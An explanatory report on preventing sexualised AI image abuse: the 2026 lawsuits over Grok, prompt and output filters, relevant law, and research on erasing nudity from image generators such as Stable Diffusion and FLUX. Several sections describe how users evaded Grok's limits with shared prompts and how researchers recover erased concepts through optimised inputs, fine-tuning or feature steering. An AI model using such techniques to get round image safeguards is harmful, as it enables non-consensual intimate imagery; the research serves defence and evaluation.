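On 23 November 2026, the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, X and the former xAI, now a SpaceX subsidiary called SpaceX Super Intelligence. Virginia alleges that the companies removed industry-standard safeguards to win users, according to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026). Virginia's complaint quotes Grok's published system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. The prompt included an instruction to "assume good intent" and a statement that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily mean that a person is underage.

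Virginia also alleges that X's January statements about its new limits were misleading. The state claims that the paywall only made the abuse profitable, that people could still make such pictures through the app and website, and that the companies were slow to act when users traded prompts that got round the limits. Popular AI (2026) reports in *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* that the state's investigators got inconsistent results when they tested Grok shortly before filing.

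SpaceX Super Intelligence replied that sexual content involving minors and explicit pictures of real people made without their consent have no place on X or in Grok. It blames people who deliberately break its safeguards, says it adjusts the protections as they change tactics, and has filed at least three federal lawsuits against them. No court has yet ruled on the states' allegations.

Both states accuse the companies under consumer protection law of misrepresenting their safeguards. Oregon also alleges that offering Grok without adequate safeguards was itself an unlawful practice. Virginia wants up to $2,500 for each wilful violation, and Oregon law allows up to $25,000. Both also want court orders to end the alleged violations. As Popular AI points out, the wording of such an order would determine how freely the engineers could choose a fix.

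### Why clothing is hard to separate from other edits

An image editor takes a photograph and changes it according to an instruction, while keeping the rest of the scene. To replace a winter coat with a summer dress, it has to generate the arms and shoulders that the coat covered, match their skin to the face, and light them like the background. Replacing the coat with a bikini takes the same skills, but the editor has to generate more of the body. A clothes shop that lets customers try on swimwear virtually needs this ability, and so does someone who wants a beach picture of themselves.

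Whether a bikini edit is harmful depends largely on facts outside the picture, above all whether the person shown agreed to it. A woman and a stranger could submit the same photograph of her with the same instruction, and the model's weights contain no information about which of them is asking. Removing the model's ability to draw bikinis would block both requests, and users could then ask for underwear or, as on X, leotards.

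Many products never need full nudity, so it seems an easier capability to remove, but Musk wrote on 14 January that, with the adult setting on, Grok was supposed to allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans (not real ones)", as in films rated R in America. A company that permits this has to keep the model's ability to draw realistic naked bodies, and a photo editor has to be able to preserve a real person's face. The model can then combine the two, as generators combine other concepts they learned separately. Only a rule about when to use these abilities can prevent this.

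If xAI had banned nudity altogether, it could have tried to remove the model's ability to generate it without giving up anything the company sold. It would still have needed another safeguard against the bikini edits.

### How filters around a hosted model work

A hosted service can check a request at several points. It can first check the prompt with a list of terms, a small classifier or a language model, and refuse or rewrite the request. An image editing service can also examine the uploaded photograph to estimate whether it shows a real person and how old that person is. Checking the prompt takes little compute because it happens before the service generates an image, but users can often describe a forbidden picture in innocent words.

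The output check examines the finished picture, so it doesn't depend on how the user phrased the request. A classifier scores the picture for nudity, violence or other categories, and the service blocks it if a score exceeds a threshold. The service can also compare the picture with the original photograph and block it if the person is wearing clearly less, even if it would accept the same picture as an upload. Because the check runs after generation, the service uses computing power even on pictures it blocks.

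Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Gold that developers can scan an image for a child and make the system more cautious if they find one. Stable Diffusion's removable safety checker worked on this principle. Creţu and colleagues found that a detector that catches most pictures of children also flags many pictures without any. Many false alarms are acceptable here because they lead to stricter rules rather than an automatic refusal.

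Services such as X also compare pictures with hashes of known abuse images. This works when somebody uploads a known image, but a newly generated picture has no hash on any list.

Account measures act on the user instead of the picture. The service can limit the number of requests, suspend people who keep trying, or report them to the police. Suppose a filter misses 1% of violating requests at random. A user with unlimited attempts needs 299 for a 95% chance of success. If the service suspends accounts after five blocked requests, the user has about a 5% chance of getting one of the first five through. Real filters fail less randomly, and someone who finds a wording that works can reuse and share it, as Virginia says Grok's users did. Still, the Centre for Information Resilience found that prolific posters made a substantial share of the abusive pictures on 7 January, so suspending a fairly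 small number of accounts might have prevented many of them.

### Errors and costs

Even an accurate filter makes many mistakes when violations are rare. Let $v$ be the share of requests that violate the rules, $c$ the share of violations that the filter catches, and $f$ the share of legitimate requests that it wrongly blocks. The share of all blocks that are mistakes is

$$\frac{(1-v)\,f}{v\,c + (1-v)\,f}$$

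A hypothetical service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 0.1%, or 10,000, violate the rules. A filter that catches 99% of these misses 100. If it also blocks 1% of the 9.99 million legitimate requests, or 99,900, about nine in ten of its blocks are mistakes. The table compares this case with a filter that raises fewer false alarms and with a day when half the requests violate the rules.

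| Invented service, 10 million requests a day | Ordinary day | Ordinary day, fewer false alarms | Wave of abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating requests | 0.1% | 0.1% | 50% |
| Violations caught | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Legitimate requests wrongly blocked | 1% | 0.05% | 1% |
| Violations missed | 100 | 100 | 50,000 |
| Legitimate requests blocked (number) | 99,900 | 4,995 | 50,000 |
| Share of blocks that are mistakes | 91% | 34% | 1% |

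A strict filter blocks some harmless requests, so a company ordinarily has reason to worry that it will annoy customers. That was a much weaker reason to leave Grok's editor open in early January, because sexualised pictures made up a large share of what it posted on X and a strict filter would have blocked comparatively few harmless requests for each harmful one. There were so many attempts that the filter would still have let through thousands of violations, which is a reason to combine it with account measures.

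The most detailed published figures on text filters come from Anthropic, which built classifiers to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical and biological weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that these cut the success rate of simulated attempts to get round Claude's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%. They also led to refusals of an additional 0.38% of real users' requests and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a two-stage design, in which a check that uses little computation screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more intensive one. This design used a fortieth of the computation of a single-stage one and refused 0.05% of real traffic. The simulated attackers wanted detailed technical instructions, so the rates may not carry over to photo edits.

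Image classifiers seem to make more mistakes. Google's ShieldGemma 2 (2025), an open model for checking pictures, found about 90% of the sexually explicit pictures in the company's own test, and about 88% of the pictures it flagged were explicit. The model that the Center for Countering Digital Hate used for Grok's pictures had an F1 score of 95%. F1 combines the share of target pictures that a classifier finds with the share of its flags that are correct. A high share of correct flags is easy to reach when most of the pictures belong to the target class, as they did in that sample. On traffic where one picture in a thousand is a violation, the same classifier would probably raise far more false flags than correct ones.

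Adler lists three drawbacks of such checks: slower responses, extra computation and refusals of harmless requests. Discarded pictures add little computation on an ordinary day. In the invented example, the service would block about 1.1% of requests, so it would waste only about 1.1% of its image generation even if it generated every picture before checking it.

### What filters do better than removal

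Speed is the clearest advantage of safeguards placed around the model. On X, the share of pictures with minimal clothing fell from about half to below a tenth in roughly two weeks. A developer who edits the weights must also test the new model for unintended damage, and may have to repeat the process when users find a garment the edit didn't cover.

A filter can also consider who is asking and what they have uploaded. It can allow a nude of an imaginary adult but refuse one based on a photograph of a colleague. It can accept an edit if the person shown has confirmed their consent, or apply different rules to a doctor with a verified account and a fourteen-year-old. Musk wrote that Grok's limits would vary by region, depending on local law. The same model can serve all these users under different rules, whereas removing a capability from the model takes it away from everyone.

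But all of this depends on the company wanting the filter to work. It can loosen a threshold as quickly as it can tighten it, or protect one product and overlook another. If Virginia's allegations are true, xAI chose not to make a serious attempt at filtering, so the case provides little evidence of how well one would have worked. Removing the capability from the model would not have solved that problem either, because xAI would have had to do it.

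### What the law requires

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted on 8 July, amends the AI Act to ban AI systems that generate CSAM or realistic intimate pictures of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026).

A company may not put a system on the market if its purpose is to produce such material. The ban covers any other system only if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can obtain without significant technical modification, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct reported misuse. Users are in breach only if they use a system in order to make the prohibited material.

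The law does not require companies to remove the capability. The European Union's explanatory recitals state that the ban should not stop developers from building the technical ability to generate or manipulate images. They list possible safeguards such as data cleaning, refusal training, prompt checks, output filters and abuse detection. Under the recitals, a safeguard is adequate if it matches the state of the art and demonstrably prevents the material or sufficiently reduces its likelihood. Editing the model's weights would presumably also count if it met this standard.

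For open-weight models, the ban may in practice come closer to requiring changes to the weights. If users can delete an output filter with a line of code, a regulator could well decide that deleting it is not a "significant technical modification" and that the filter is therefore inadequate. It is less clear whether fine-tuning counts as significant. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and is taking comments until 8 January 2027.

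Most of the bikini pictures that caused the outrage probably fall outside the new ban. The ban covers exposed genitals, buttocks and breasts and sexually explicit activity, and its recitals exclude partly nude pictures that show none of these. The recitals also exempt try-on services that expose no intimate parts, and medical uses with consent. The ban also doesn't cover edits that don't increase exposure, such as a new background, so comparing the edited picture with the original matters in law as well as in filter design.

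Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). On the ban's first day, nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible, according to a German think tank cited in UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, which relays a Politico report. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed authorities to supervise the AI Act.

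British law mainly targets the people who make and share the images. The Online Safety Act 2023 made it a crime in England and Wales to share a fake intimate image of someone without their consent. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it a crime to create or request one, with effect from February 2026. Making indecent "pseudo-photographs" of children, which include realistic computer-generated images, has been illegal since the 1990s. The Crime and Policing Bill, as introduced in February 2025, proposed banning tools made or adapted to produce child abuse images. In January 2026, after the outcry over Grok, the government announced that the bill would also ban nudification tools. A general-purpose generator is not normally made for either purpose, so it may well fall outside both bans. The Online Safety Act separately requires platforms to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content,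 and the regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January 2026.

US federal criminal law covers computer-generated child abuse images that are indistinguishable from photographs of real children. Riana Pfefferkorn, a legal scholar at Stanford, told Gold that Section 230, which shields platforms from liability for users' posts, has never prevented enforcement of federal criminal law. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 also makes it a crime to publish intimate images of a person without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act sets no requirements for how developers build models.

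## Erased Stable Diffusion and later methods: removing a concept from an image generator

Safeguards like those around Grok work only while whoever runs the model keeps them on. Concept erasure changes the image generator's weights, so every copy of the edited model includes the change. Most of the research uses Stable Diffusion 1.4, which is long out of date, but anyone can download it, edit it and compare their results with earlier ones.

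### Training a model to turn away from a concept

Training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on filtered data took 150,000 hours of processor time, according to *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*. That paper introduced Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which takes much less computation and needs only the name of the concept to be removed, not pictures of it.

ESD uses two copies of the model. One stays frozen with its original weights $\theta^*$, while the program trains the other, whose weights are $\theta$. In each training step, the copy in training partly generates a picture from a prompt such as "nudity". The frozen copy then estimates the noise in this unfinished picture twice, with the prompt and without it. The difference between the estimates is the prompt's contribution, which ordinary guidance amplifies to make a picture follow its caption. ESD subtracts it, and trains the other copy to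 return the result whenever it receives that prompt:

$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) \leftarrow \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, t) - \eta\left[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, t, c) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, t)\right]$$

Here $\eta$ sets the strength of the erasure. Suppose the frozen copy estimates the noise at one point in the picture as 0.2 without the prompt and 0.5 with it. The prompt contributes 0.3, so the target is −0.1 at $\eta = 1$ and −0.7 at $\eta = 3$. At $\eta = 0$ the target would be 0.2, and the word would merely have no effect on the model's estimate. The researchers repeated this step 1,000 times, with one picture each time.

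The formula comes from a statement about probabilities. The edited model should produce a picture $x$ with probability

$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)^{\eta}}$$

where $P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)$ is the probability, according to the original model, that the picture shows the concept. Take two pictures that the original model produces equally often, one with a 90% probability of showing nudity and one with 0.9%. At $\eta = 1$, the edited model should produce the second a hundred times as often as the first.

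The outcome also depends on which layers the program trains. The prompt influences the image through Stable Diffusion's cross-attention layers, while the other layers help to draw a car whether or not the prompt contains the word "car". ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers and suits artists' names. It removes Van Gogh's style when a prompt mentions him and hardly affects other painters' styles. ESD-u trains the other layers and suits nudity, which often appears when nobody asked for it. When the researchers used ESD-u to remove Van Gogh's style, it also removed parts of that style from pictures in other artists' styles.

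### What ESD removed

On the 4,703 I2P prompts, the original model produced 796 pictures with exposed body parts and the ESD-u model produced 134, a reduction of 83%. Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was trained on filtered data, produced 417. Increasing the edit strength $\eta$ removed more nudity but did more damage to pictures of other subjects. A classifier's accuracy on pictures of ordinary objects fell by 7% at $\eta = 1$ and by 34% at $\eta = 10$, where the edit removed 92% of the nudity.

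In a test of removing artists' styles, 13 people compared each picture with five genuine works and rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the same artist had made it. The test covered four living or recent artists and one manga series. Other genuine works by the same artist averaged 3.85, and Stable Diffusion's imitations averaged 3.21, slightly above works by similar human artists. After ESD-x, the imitations averaged 1.12. Two methods that steer the model away from the artist during generation, without changing its weights, produced averages of 2.00 and 2.22.

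Objects were harder to remove. The researchers erased ten classes of object, one at a time, and the share of pictures in which a classifier recognised the erased object fell from 78% to 13% on average. For churches it was still 54%, because the model kept drawing the buildings, only without crosses. Erasing one object also reduced recognition of the other nine, from 78% to 63% on average, and to 49% when the erased object was a French horn.

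The paper claimed that users could not bypass the edit even with access to the model's weights. But its experiments used ordinary prompts, and later tests showed that the claim was wrong.

### Unified Concept Editing: new weights from one calculation

A cross-attention layer multiplies the vector $c$ that represents a piece of text by two matrices. One product helps determine where in the picture the text applies, and the other carries what it contributes. In *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023) replace both matrices without any training, in less than a minute. The developer lists the concepts to edit, $E$, with a desired output $v_i^*$ for each, and the concepts to preserve, $P$. The new matrix $W$ minimises

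$$\sum_{c_i \in E} \lVert W c_i - v_i^* \rVert^2 + \sum_{c_j \in P} \lVert W c_j - W^{\text{old}} c_j \rVert^2$$

The first sum measures how far the edited concepts are from their new outputs, and the second how far the preserved ones have moved. This is a least-squares problem. To write its solution briefly, put the vectors of all the listed concepts side by side as the columns of a matrix $C$, and their desired outputs, in the same order, as the columns of a matrix $V$. For a preserved concept, the desired output is simply the old one. Setting the derivative with respect to $W$ to zero gives $W C C^T = V C^T$, and therefore

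$$W = V C^T \left(C C^T\right)^{-1}$$

The developer sets $v_i^*$ to the original output for a general word such as "art" to erase an artist, or for an empty prompt to erase nudity. The same formula can rebalance the genders in portraits if the target for "doctor" also contains the right amounts of "male" and "female". Across 35 professions, this reduced the average deviation from an even gender split to 22%, from 67%.

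Two-dimensional vectors are enough to show how such an edit can go wrong. Let the old matrix be the identity, which leaves every vector as it is. The developer wants to send (1, 0), say "Van Gogh", to zero and to preserve (0.6, 0.8), say "Monet". The solution is

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.75 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

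This moves Van Gogh to (0, 0) and leaves Monet at (0.6, 0.8), as the developer asked. But it also moves a third painter, whom the developer forgot to list, from (0.8, 0.6) to (0.45, 0.6). That vector is a quarter shorter than before and points in the same direction as Monet's, so a prompt for the third painter would now produce something like a weak Monet.

Adding the third painter to the list of preserved concepts doesn't solve the problem. The three demands then conflict, and the formula returns a compromise in which Van Gogh comes back faintly, at (0.07, 0), while Monet moves to (0.76, 0.8) and the third painter to (0.59, 0.6). Real text vectors have hundreds of dimensions and leave more room, but a long list of edits can use it up. Gandikota and colleagues erased up to 1,000 artists from Stable Diffusion, preserving the rest of the 1,000 each time, and measured the effect on everyday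 prompts:

| Artists erased | CLIP score (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3 | 14.5 |
| 10 | 31.5 | 15.6 |
| 100 | 30.1 | 15.1 |
| 500 | 21.1 | 72.4 |
| 1,000 | 16.8 | 85.5 |

The model broke down between 100 and 500 erasures, so the paper's claim that the method can modify hundreds of concepts in one pass seems overstated for artists. It did very well with few edits. When the team erased the same ten objects as in the ESD experiment, one at a time, recognition of the erased object fell to 3% and the other objects were unaffected. The method was weaker on nudity, removing 49% compared with 64% for ESD-u in the same test.

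### Newer methods and newer generators

Recent methods leave little nudity in the images Stable Diffusion 1.4 generates from prompts like those in I2P. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026) reports that its strictest version cut the number of exposed body parts a detector found from 646 to 15, and that other recent methods left 18 to 23. It also warns that suppression this strict may affect related subjects. These counts are comparable only within a paper, since detector settings and counting rules differ between papers.

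FLUX, a newer and much larger model, combines text and picture in a different kind of layer, so edits designed for Stable Diffusion's cross-attention do not carry over. Zhang and colleagues switched off some of its neurons. A program learned which ones to switch off by comparing finished pictures, and it needed only twenty prompts. The goal was for a prompt about nudity to give the picture that the original model would give for an empty prompt, and for a neutral prompt to give the same picture as before. The share of pictures with nudity fell from 64% to 4% on ordinary prompts that asked for it, while FID rose only from 40.4 to 41.3. On three sets of adversarial prompts, which a program had written to get round erasure, the share fell from around 80% to between 12% and 19%. ESD, adapted to the same model, left 22% on the ordinary prompts and 45% to 59% on the adversarial ones.

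Another approach edits the text encoder and leaves the image network unchanged, so the network can still draw everything it could before. Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, train only the encoder's first block but measure success at its last block, where the meaning of the whole prompt comes together. They chose this design because aiming at the first block directly did too much damage in a preliminary test. It cut inappropriate pictures from 25% to under 1%, but lowered the CLIP score on everyday prompts from 0.31 to 0.19. The edited encoder also works without further training in other generators that use the same encoder, including FLUX.

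Prompts are an imprecise way to specify what to erase. In *Beyond Text Prompts*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) note that an edit based on the word "gun" can miss other descriptions of a gun, while one based on pictures of guns can also suppress cameras, which have a similar shape. Their method blends many descriptions of the concept in random proportions, so that the edit also covers the wordings in between, and adds reference pictures at several scales to distinguish the object from things that resemble it. They also propose testing how erasure affects lookalikes such as cameras, which standard scores largely miss.

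*MACE* erases up to 100 concepts at once. It trains a small add-on for each concept, then merges the add-ons into the model with a calculation like Unified Concept Editing's. Kim and Qi describe a method that makes more than 1,000 edits at once, though an edit can be much smaller than erasing a concept. *Empty SPACE* keeps the direct calculation but adds a term that guarantees a solution, and produces a matrix of mostly zeros.

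Some newer generators build a picture piece by piece, as a language model writes a sentence, and have no denoising steps. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) reports that *MACE* does not work on them because it relies on those steps. *Obliviate* (2026) adapted negative guidance to three such models. As with ESD, greater strength erased more of the concept but reduced picture quality, and one of the three, EMU3-Gen, was especially sensitive. The standard is stricter for video, because a clip fails if unwanted content appears in any frame. One published method, SAFREE, covers both video and still images, but it steers each generation and leaves the weights unchanged.

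### Steering away from a concept or destroying it

If an edited model produces a picture of an empty lawn for the prompt "a photo of a dog", the picture alone does not show whether the edit removed the model's ability to draw dogs or only suppressed it. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish removal from suppression for seven erasure methods and 13 concepts. Rohit Gandikota and David Bau, who co-wrote the paper, had also developed ESD and Unified Concept Editing.

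The team distinguishes between methods that steer the model away from a concept and methods that destroy the concept, making the model unlikely to draw it whatever the input. To test the edited models, they used a program to search for text inputs that would bring the concept back. They also had the models complete pictures of the concept with a part missing, and pictures that the original model had begun. In other tests, they added randomness during generation or used a classifier to push the unfinished picture towards the concept. The table gives the share of pictures in which an automatic classifier recognised the concept.

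| Method | Ordinary prompt | Optimised text input | Picture begun by the original model | Extra randomness | Unrelated concepts (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unified Concept Editing | 4% | 71% | 43% | 22% | 75% |
| ESD-x | 4% | 66% | 38% | 31% | 71% |
| ESD-u | 1% | 32% | 33% | 28% | 70% |
| RECE | 4% | 58% | 37% | 13% | 72% |
| Task Vector | 2% | 6% | 2% | 11% | 60% |
| STEREO | 0% | 6% | 3% | 1% | 53% |
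| Gradient ascent | 1% | 1% | 1% | 3% | 52% |

All seven methods look almost equally good on ordinary prompts, but the other tests separate them. Unified Concept Editing and both versions of ESD mostly steer the model away from the concept. On this evidence, RECE does too, though it repeats the direct calculation against inputs that bring the concept back. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to get pictures of the concept wrong, comes closest to destroying the concept. It also did the most damage to unrelated concepts, which the classifier recognised in only about half of its pictures.

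Two methods fit neither description well. Task Vector trains a copy of the model to draw the concept more readily, then shifts the model's weights in the opposite direction. It withstood the search for text inputs, but the edited model could still fill in a missing part of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*. STEREO finds prompts that bring the concept back and trains against them. Its rate rose from 3% to 21% when the original model had completed ten of the fifty steps instead of five.

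A high rate in some of these tests doesn't prove that the model had kept the concept, because an optimised text input and a half-finished picture both supply information about it. The classifier may also recognise a golf ball from the part of the picture that was already there. The results with extra randomness are better evidence because randomness adds no such information, although the team kept the best of several attempts. Even a standard, moderately random way of generating pictures brought the concept back in 13% to 20% of cases for ESD and Unified Concept Editing. Lu and colleagues conclude that most existing methods steer the model away from a concept rather than eliminating it.

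### An audit with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of many features, only a few active at a time. Shi, Wei and colleagues (*What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, 2026) used such networks to find features that respond to a concept in the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 but less after erasure. They then strengthened about 30 of these features in the edited model, without changing its weights or the prompt, and counted how often the concept returned in scenes they had not used to choose the features.

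The team applied six erasure methods to 13 concepts and could audit 67 of the 78 combinations. They counted a concept as recovered if it appeared at least 20 percentage points more often than when they strengthened random features. The erased concept met that standard in 40 of the 67 combinations. Objects and nudity returned in 26 of 28 cases, but artists' styles and copyrighted characters or logos returned in only 14 of 39. The success rate for nudity ranged from 48% to 77%, depending on the erasure method.

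The figure of 40 is probably too high. The team tried two rules for choosing where to intervene, which recovered 22 and 37 combinations, and counted a combination as recovered if either rule worked on the same test scenes. They call this part of the study exploratory. Cats had returned in 76% of pictures after Unified Concept Editing, but in a new test with settings fixed beforehand they returned in 7 of 48, compared with none for random features. A pilot on FLUX found almost no difference, with 11 of 48 pictures against 8. The detector also makes mistakes, sometimes accepting cat fur without a cat.

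Successful recoveries are also hard to interpret. The added signal comes from the original model and can produce the concept even when the prompt doesn't mention it, so the edited model may be drawing on what the researchers supplied. Failures are just as hard to interpret, because a simpler intervention restored the brushwork of Van Gogh and Monet, which the selected features mostly did not. The audit shows that many edited models can still turn such a signal into a picture, but it doesn't establish how much of the concept they have kept.

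### What else the model loses

Image scores such as FID can miss serious damage. In *Erasure or Erosion?*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) removed nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 17 methods, then asked for harmless combinations such as "a green banana and a brown dog". They used two benchmarks, T2I-CompBench++ and GenEval, to score whether the right objects appeared in the right colours, numbers and positions. The table shows some of the results, with changes relative to the original model.

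| Method | Nudity removed | T2I-CompBench++ | GenEval | Nudity prompts reworded to be harmless | FID (original 17.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPM | 59% | +0.4% | +0.9% | −3% | 18.0 |
| Unified Concept Editing | 94% | +1.2% | −4% | −2% | 18.2 |
| ESD | 93% | −11% | −11% | −9% | 18.0 |
| MACE | 90% | −17% | −16% | −37% | 18.8 |
| ACE | 99.5% | 0% | +1.5% | −15% | 18.3 |
| AdvUnlearn | 100% | −37% | −10% | −65% | 18.5 |
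| SalUn | 100% | −48% | −70% | −74% | 23.0 |
| EraseDiff | 100% | −84% | −97% | −93% | 73.1 |

AdvUnlearn raised FID by less than one point, but the model often left out the first object in a prompt. It also did much worse on prompts that the researchers had edited, for example from "a naked man" to "a man". Performance on positions fell most on average, although the original model scored only 0.033 out of 1 on them in GenEval, so percentage changes there mean little.

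Komaei Koma and colleagues describe a consistent trade-off between erasure and composition, though their own results are more encouraging. ACE removed nearly all the nudity with no average loss on either benchmark, but it did worse at placing objects and on the reworded prompts. Unified Concept Editing removed as much as ESD with less loss. However, the study did not test whether attacks could bring the nudity back, and Unified Concept Editing was among the easiest methods to reverse in tests by Lu and colleagues. All these methods start from a finished model that, unlike designs with detachable parts, was not trained to keep nudity separate from other knowledge of the human body.

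Broader targets give worse results. *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 methods on removing nudity, violence and horror together, defined by 14 keywords from "genitalia" to "distorted face". ESD-u removed 5% of the unsafe pictures, Unified Concept Editing 26%, MACE 34% and AdvUnlearn 71%. The original ESD paper reported 83%, but it tested only nudity and used a different detector, so the two results do not conflict. Chen and colleagues attribute the 5% to settings that need adjusting for each concept, so a developer cannot expect the published 83% to hold for a new target.

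MACE had by far the worst picture quality in this comparison. Its FID was 51, compared with 19 when Komaei Koma and colleagues used it to remove only nudity. Different settings may explain part of the gap, but the number and vagueness of the target concepts probably matter more. The methods that change weights did worst on horror, which often depends on mood more than on any object in the picture. SalUn treated the whole human body as nudity and removed feet, armpits and bellies even more thoroughly than genitals, breasts and buttocks.

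The strongest setting of the steering method by Schramowski and colleagues achieved the best result, 92%. The method does not change the model's weights, but it reduced picture quality.

### How much effort erasure adds

Defenders of erasure can reply that an edit is useful if it makes misuse harder, even when the concept can still be recovered. Chen and colleagues point out that a simple change to the code can switch off steering. Getting around an edit usually takes more knowledge and more attempts.

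In the experiment on FLUX, a user who asked for nudity would have needed 3 attempts for a 95% chance of success with the original model and 74 with the edited one, according to the formula Creţu and colleagues used to count attempts. Adversarial prompts that work 19% of the time reduce the 74 to 15. Even 74 attempts take only about 12 minutes at ten seconds a picture, so the edit would hardly stop someone determined. It does much more for people who never wanted such pictures, because they don't search for ways around it.

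Some recovery tests also overstate the danger because they need the original model, and anyone who has that has no reason to repair the edited one. Copies of the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 are widely available, so erasing nudity from it now protects few people. The case for erasure is stronger when the developer edits a new model before anyone else can download it. Even then, Shi and colleagues cite evidence that a little fine-tuning can restore erased concepts, and the Sprigatito experiment suggests that this could happen even after complete removal.

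On a hosted service, users cannot access the weights, and the company can also filter the edited model's output. Suppose the filter misses 1% of nude pictures at random. With the original FLUX, a user would need 467 attempts for a 95% chance of getting one through. With the edited model, the user would need about 7,500, which gives the service far more opportunities to notice and suspend the account.

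## FLUX.2: suppression by fine-tuning before an open-weight release

Black Forest Labs changed the weights of FLUX.2 to prevent abuse before anyone else could download them. The German company, founded by creators of Stable Diffusion, released FLUX.2 dev in November 2025. The model has 32 billion weights, and Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2* (2025) describes it as the most powerful open-weight model then available for generating and editing images. By February 2026, the company had also released four smaller versions, called klein.

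### Why open-weight developers depend on the weights

xAI could tighten Grok's filters within days because it ran the model itself. A developer that publishes weights cannot recall the copies people have downloaded, and it has little chance of enforcing a licence against someone working alone at home. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, therefore concentrate on measures that users cannot easily undo, mainly selecting the training data and changing the trained weights. They also want developers to test how a model behaves after hostile fine-tuning, because altered versions cause much of the abuse.

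As evidence that such measures matter, they counted the variants of each Stable Diffusion generation that users had tagged as explicit on Civitai, a website where people share altered models. Stability AI had filtered explicit pictures out of the training data only for version 2. The last row of the table is derived from the other two.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit variants | 37,075 | 186 | 19,015 |
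| Explicit variants per other variant | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Other variants (approximate) | 76,000 | 900 | 28,000 |

Version 2 had 200 times fewer explicit variants than version 1, but it also had about 80 times fewer other variants. Most of the gap therefore reflects how few people built on version 2, and the filter was only one of users' complaints about that version. The fall in the ratio of explicit to other variants, from 0.49 to 0.20, is probably a better guide to the filter's specific effect.

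People who wanted explicit pictures could keep using version 1, but extra obstacles can reduce harm without preventing all of it. Kamachee and colleagues give this reason for rejecting what they call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, that safeguards on a new model don't help when unprotected ones are already available. The argument is weakest when the new model is much better than the unprotected ones, because its safeguards then keep the better tool from people who won't make the effort to alter it.

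### What Black Forest Labs changed

Black Forest Labs first filtered the training data, according to its *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026). It removed several categories of nude and pornographic pictures, partly to stop the model from combining lawful material into an unlawful image. It also removed known CSAM with the help of the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF). The company had joined the IWF in March 2025, which gave it access to more than 2.7 million hashes of abuse images, according to the foundation's *IWF and Black Forest Labs join forces to combat harmful AI-generated content* (2025).

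Outsiders cannot check how well this filtering worked. The European Open Source AI Index's *FLUX* entry records that no list of data sources could be found for FLUX.2 dev, whereas LAION's dataset was public.

Black Forest Labs then fine-tuned the models in several rounds to suppress NCII and CSAM, covering both text prompts and uploaded photographs. The *FLUX.2-dev* model card describes the aim as "suppressing certain concepts in the trained model". The company doesn't claim to have removed the underlying ability. It also doesn't name the concepts or explain the training method, so outsiders can't tell how closely the method resembles published ones such as Erased Stable Diffusion.

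An image model cannot decline a request in words, so a safe response has to be a different picture from the one requested. During testing, human labellers recorded whether a model had ignored the prompt, cropped the image or obscured part of it, and the company used these records to improve the fine-tuning.

The licences for FLUX.2 dev and the two klein models with 9 billion weights also require users to run filters or review the output by hand, and Black Forest Labs says it may check known deployers at random. The company released the two 4-billion-weight klein models under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence without this requirement, and only encourages filters for them. Its *FLUX.2 klein base 4B* model card prohibits NCII and the exploitation of children, but also states that nothing in the card restricts the licence.

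Even with business customers who run a model on their own computers, Black Forest Labs depends largely on cooperation. Its *EU Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* state that it has "no control" over these customers' filtering, although it may require them to use reasonable filters. The safeguards in the weights matter most for the 4-billion-weight models, which people can run on ordinary gaming computers and legally use without a filter.

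### The evaluation of February 2026

Black Forest Labs commissioned Cinder, an outside firm, to test the models at several stages of training and to run the same evaluation on rival open-weight models. The evaluation used about 3,800 prompts, some with uploaded pictures. To identify potential NCII, human labellers considered whether the person shown was undressed and still identifiable, among other factors. For CSAM, they considered the person's apparent age, any nudity and other sexual or abusive features.

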